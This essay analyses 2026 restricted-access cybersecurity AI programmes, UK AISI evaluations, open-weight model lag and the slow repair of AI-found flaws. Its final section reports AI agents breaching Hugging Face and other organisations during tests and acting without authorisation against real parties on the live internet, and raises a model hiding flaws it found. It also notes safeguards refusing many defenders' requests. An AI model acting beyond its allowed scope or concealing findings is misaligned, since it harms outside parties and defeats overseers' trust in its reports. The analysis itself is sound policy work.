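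Anthropic then began to separate access to the model from access to its most dangerous skill. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, but blocked cyber work that could also help attackers. In August it let business customers scan their own code with the unrestricted version, Claude Mythos 5, through a product that lists flaws and suggests repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a customer who receives only a repair cannot instruct the model to build an attack. From October, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of direct access.

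OpenAI started its own programme, Daybreak, in May. CyberScoop describes three levels: the ordinary GPT-5.5, a more permissive version for approved defenders, and a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, reserved for controlled uses. OpenAI checks the identity of users given the extra freedom, limits the scope of their work and oversees them more closely. In August it reorganised the programme into two tiers. UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* describes Daybreak Blue as the entry point for most companies' security teams, while only "trusted customer partners" can use Daybreak Red, which lets them test whether an attack would work.

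Engadget reported in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* that OpenAI slowed development of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, in August after finding large advances in its hacking ability. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI called Astra its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in its safety rules. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get its full abilities. OpenAI said it would widen this access through Daybreak.

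### What the British tests measured

Anthropic and OpenAI both had a commercial interest in describing their models as powerful, but Britain's AISI tested several of them independently. In one kind of test, a model has to solve a self-contained security puzzle. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of these before April 2025.

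In a harder test, "The Last Ones", a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, and also finished a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

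OpenAI's models were close behind at first, then moved ahead. AISI's count in May had GPT-5.5 finishing "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier figure of two of ten. In that comparison, GPT-5.5 also solved 71.4% of the expert-level puzzles, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. OpenAI says its later GPT-5.6 Sol finished the simulation in seven of ten attempts.

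These networks are easier targets than most real ones. No defenders respond to the attack, the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly protected company systems by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI's estimates of how fast models are improving are also rough. In February it estimated that the length of cyber task a model can reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, but only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, so the test is almost too easy to measure the best models.

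Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes closer to real conditions, because the security firm used current commercial products and planted no flaws in them. Astra succeeded in 63% of the easy challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol in 14%.

### The head start as a sum

A head start helps defenders with a given flaw only if

wait for access + finding + checking and reporting + writing the repair + installing it < time until attackers have an equally capable model.

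The right-hand side depends on who the attackers are. Criminals cannot easily misuse a rival company's closed model if its safeguards work, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The most useful figure is therefore AISI's July estimate that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases this estimate on two comparisons. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as models from February on the short puzzles and a model from the previous November on the simulated networks.

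Both older models came before the jump in ability that AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon an open-weight model will make the same jump. If the same lag applied, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have appeared between early August and early November. In June, Anthropic guessed that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months.

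A test of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, suggests that this part of the lag was holding. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models. TechInformed reports that it completed an average of 17 steps of "The Last Ones", while the leading American models completed 28.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, completed 16, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind on this one measure. Three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 had not matched the 22 steps that model completed in its first test.

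Anthropic's figures cover some of the stages on the left-hand side. According to its May update, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to repair. The software industry conventionally publishes a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a repair if that comes sooner, so that users have time to install the repair. The table uses those 45 days for installation, an assumed 30 days for checking and reporting, and no time for finding. It measures the head start from 7 April.

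| Case | Days until users are protected | Margin if the head start is 4 months (122 days) | Margin if it is 7 months (214 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access on 7 April, repair in two weeks | 89 | 33 days to spare | 125 days to spare |
| Access on 7 April, repair takes 90 days | 165 | 43 days late | 49 days to spare |
| Access on 2 June, repair in two weeks | 145 | 23 days late | 69 days to spare |
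| Access on 21 August, repair in two weeks | 225 | 103 days late | 11 days late |

The convention allows 45 days, but many organisations may take longer. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the software's maintainers release a repair, and notes that this does not guarantee that users have installed it. In the first case, checking and repair take 44 days, which leaves users 78 days to install the repair if the head start is four months and 170 if it is seven. A hospital that updates its systems every quarter would be too late with a four-month head start but in time with a seven-month one.

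Waiting for access is also less harmful to most organisations than the table suggests, because they buy their software. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, its customers only need to install the fix. The later rows mainly describe organisations that have to search their own code.

### Many flaws found, few repaired

Finding flaws turned out to be the easy part. Anthropic reported on 22 May that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 it considered serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

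Repairs came much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The public counts of Anthropic (2026) for 2 November cover flaws of every severity:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models had found | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms had confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers, some without outside review | 5,087 |
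| Reports that maintainers had answered | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers had repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the reported flaws. They had repaired 421 by late August, so since then they had been repairing about three a day. At that pace, the remaining 4,458 would take four years. This estimate is pessimistic because some reports are mistaken, some flaws are not worth repairing and Anthropic probably misses some repairs. But over the same ten weeks, its models produced nearly 12,000 new candidate flaws. The average repair time of two weeks covers only the flaws that maintainers repaired, so it is a poor guide to how long the others will take.

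Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. The company says that human checking limits how fast it can report flaws. Byrnes predicted this handicap for defenders, whose AI systems have to wait for people. But the waiting has a clear purpose here, since false reports would waste the maintainers' time and a bad repair could break software that millions of people use.

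Repairs go faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. By then, open-source maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Labour and organisation limited repairs more than the AI's ability did, so money for maintainers might protect more people than a better model would. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since it set up a fund in August that offers $35 million in free use of Claude to groups that repair open-source software, though this pays for more AI and only indirectly for more people to do the repairs.

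In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), an outside analyst, examined Anthropic's public ledger in the programme's fifth month and found the results less impressive than the announcements. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers had repaired 18 of the flaws before Anthropic told them. The ledger listed 202 repairs, but Anthropic reported 421 in its summary. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check his counts. He still considers AI a very valuable tool for finding flaws.

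He also doubted Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of the reviewed findings were real. Part of the explanation is that Anthropic counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix as real, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Those flaws exist, but fixing them may not protect anyone.

### Who was left out

In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At the time, about 200 organisations chosen by Anthropic had Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the newest of these organisations. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access.

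Starting with companies whose software is widely used is reasonable, because one repair then protects millions of people. But a private company was deciding who would be safer, and outsiders could not examine most of its choices. Its partners abroad also depended on the American government. In June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, a suspension that Cyber Security News dates to 12 June. Defenders who rely on such a model can lose it suddenly for political reasons.

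Defenders outside the programmes had to use the public models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them saw frontier models' safeguards refuse a high share of their requests. When AISI tested open-weight models for attacks, safeguards did little to hinder it. Attackers may also pay less. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and a little over a dollar with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. A strict filter on a closed model can therefore put a small hospital's security team at a disadvantage against a criminal who uses open-weight models.

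Many organisations also lack the staff to install fixes quickly, whichever model finds the flaws. A joint report by three security associations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that in the near term organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

### Did holding the models back affect the race?

Restricting Mythos Preview did not keep Anthropic's closest rival from reaching the same level. AISI dates both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to April, so OpenAI must have been training its model before Anthropic announced anything, and the announcement can't have caused GPT-5.5. It may still have encouraged later projects by showing developers and governments how valuable such a model could be, but nobody has measured that.

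AISI's explanation for the pace suggests that restricting one model would have little effect on other developers. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently, so a company that improves its programming assistant will probably make it better at hacking too. Leaving hacking out of the training data, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi 3.1, may therefore achieve less than Buterin hoped.

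The restrictions may have slowed weaker developers a little. If Chinese companies improve their models by training them on the outputs of American ones, as Anthropic claims, they could learn less from a model that only 200 organisations can use. Kimi K3's weak results are consistent with this, but an ordinary lag could also explain them.

The trial had a clearer effect on how companies release models. By August both Anthropic and OpenAI were selling a filtered model to the public and a less restricted one to approved defenders, and OpenAI accepted delays to Astra because of its capabilities. Neither company had to fall behind to start releasing models this way, which probably made the arrangement easier to accept than a pause.

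But the arrangement also gives careful companies a reason to keep racing. Defenders get a head start only if their supplier is ahead, and the head start ends as others catch up, so the supplier has to build a stronger model to provide the next one. Anthropic itself wrote, when it launched Project Glasswing, that the new cyber abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI. Each stronger model also raises the level of ability that attackers will reach a few months later. Defenders benefit overall only if they repair flaws faster than new models find them, which they have not yet done in open-source software.

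The absence of a disaster does not show whether the programmes worked. Epoch AI describes sceptics who think Anthropic exaggerated, pointing out that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview and that its launch caused no cyber catastrophe. But the safeguards on GPT-5.5 may have held, the repairs may have helped, or criminals may have been slow to use the model. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how often attackers tried to use flaws that the programmes had already closed.

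### Dangers inside the tests, and limits beyond software

The tools themselves caused some of the year's incidents. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in tests it had set up wrongly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). AISI had the same problem that month. It found that an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge. Defenders who run such agents on their own networks take on some of this risk.

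It is also uncertain how far the results apply outside software. AISI says its findings about open-weight models cannot be extended to other abilities, and making and delivering a vaccine is much slower than sending a software update. If maintainers could not keep up with the flaws AI found in software, where repair is easy, there is little reason to expect defenders to keep up with engineered diseases.

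A superintelligence would change the trial more fundamentally. In 2026 people chose the targets of the defensive work, and the defenders' models were at least as capable as the attackers'. Nobody tested what happens when the AI is the attacker, or when the defenders' own model works against them. A security firm can confirm a flaw that a model reports by reproducing it, but it has no comparable way to discover flaws the model found and did not report.
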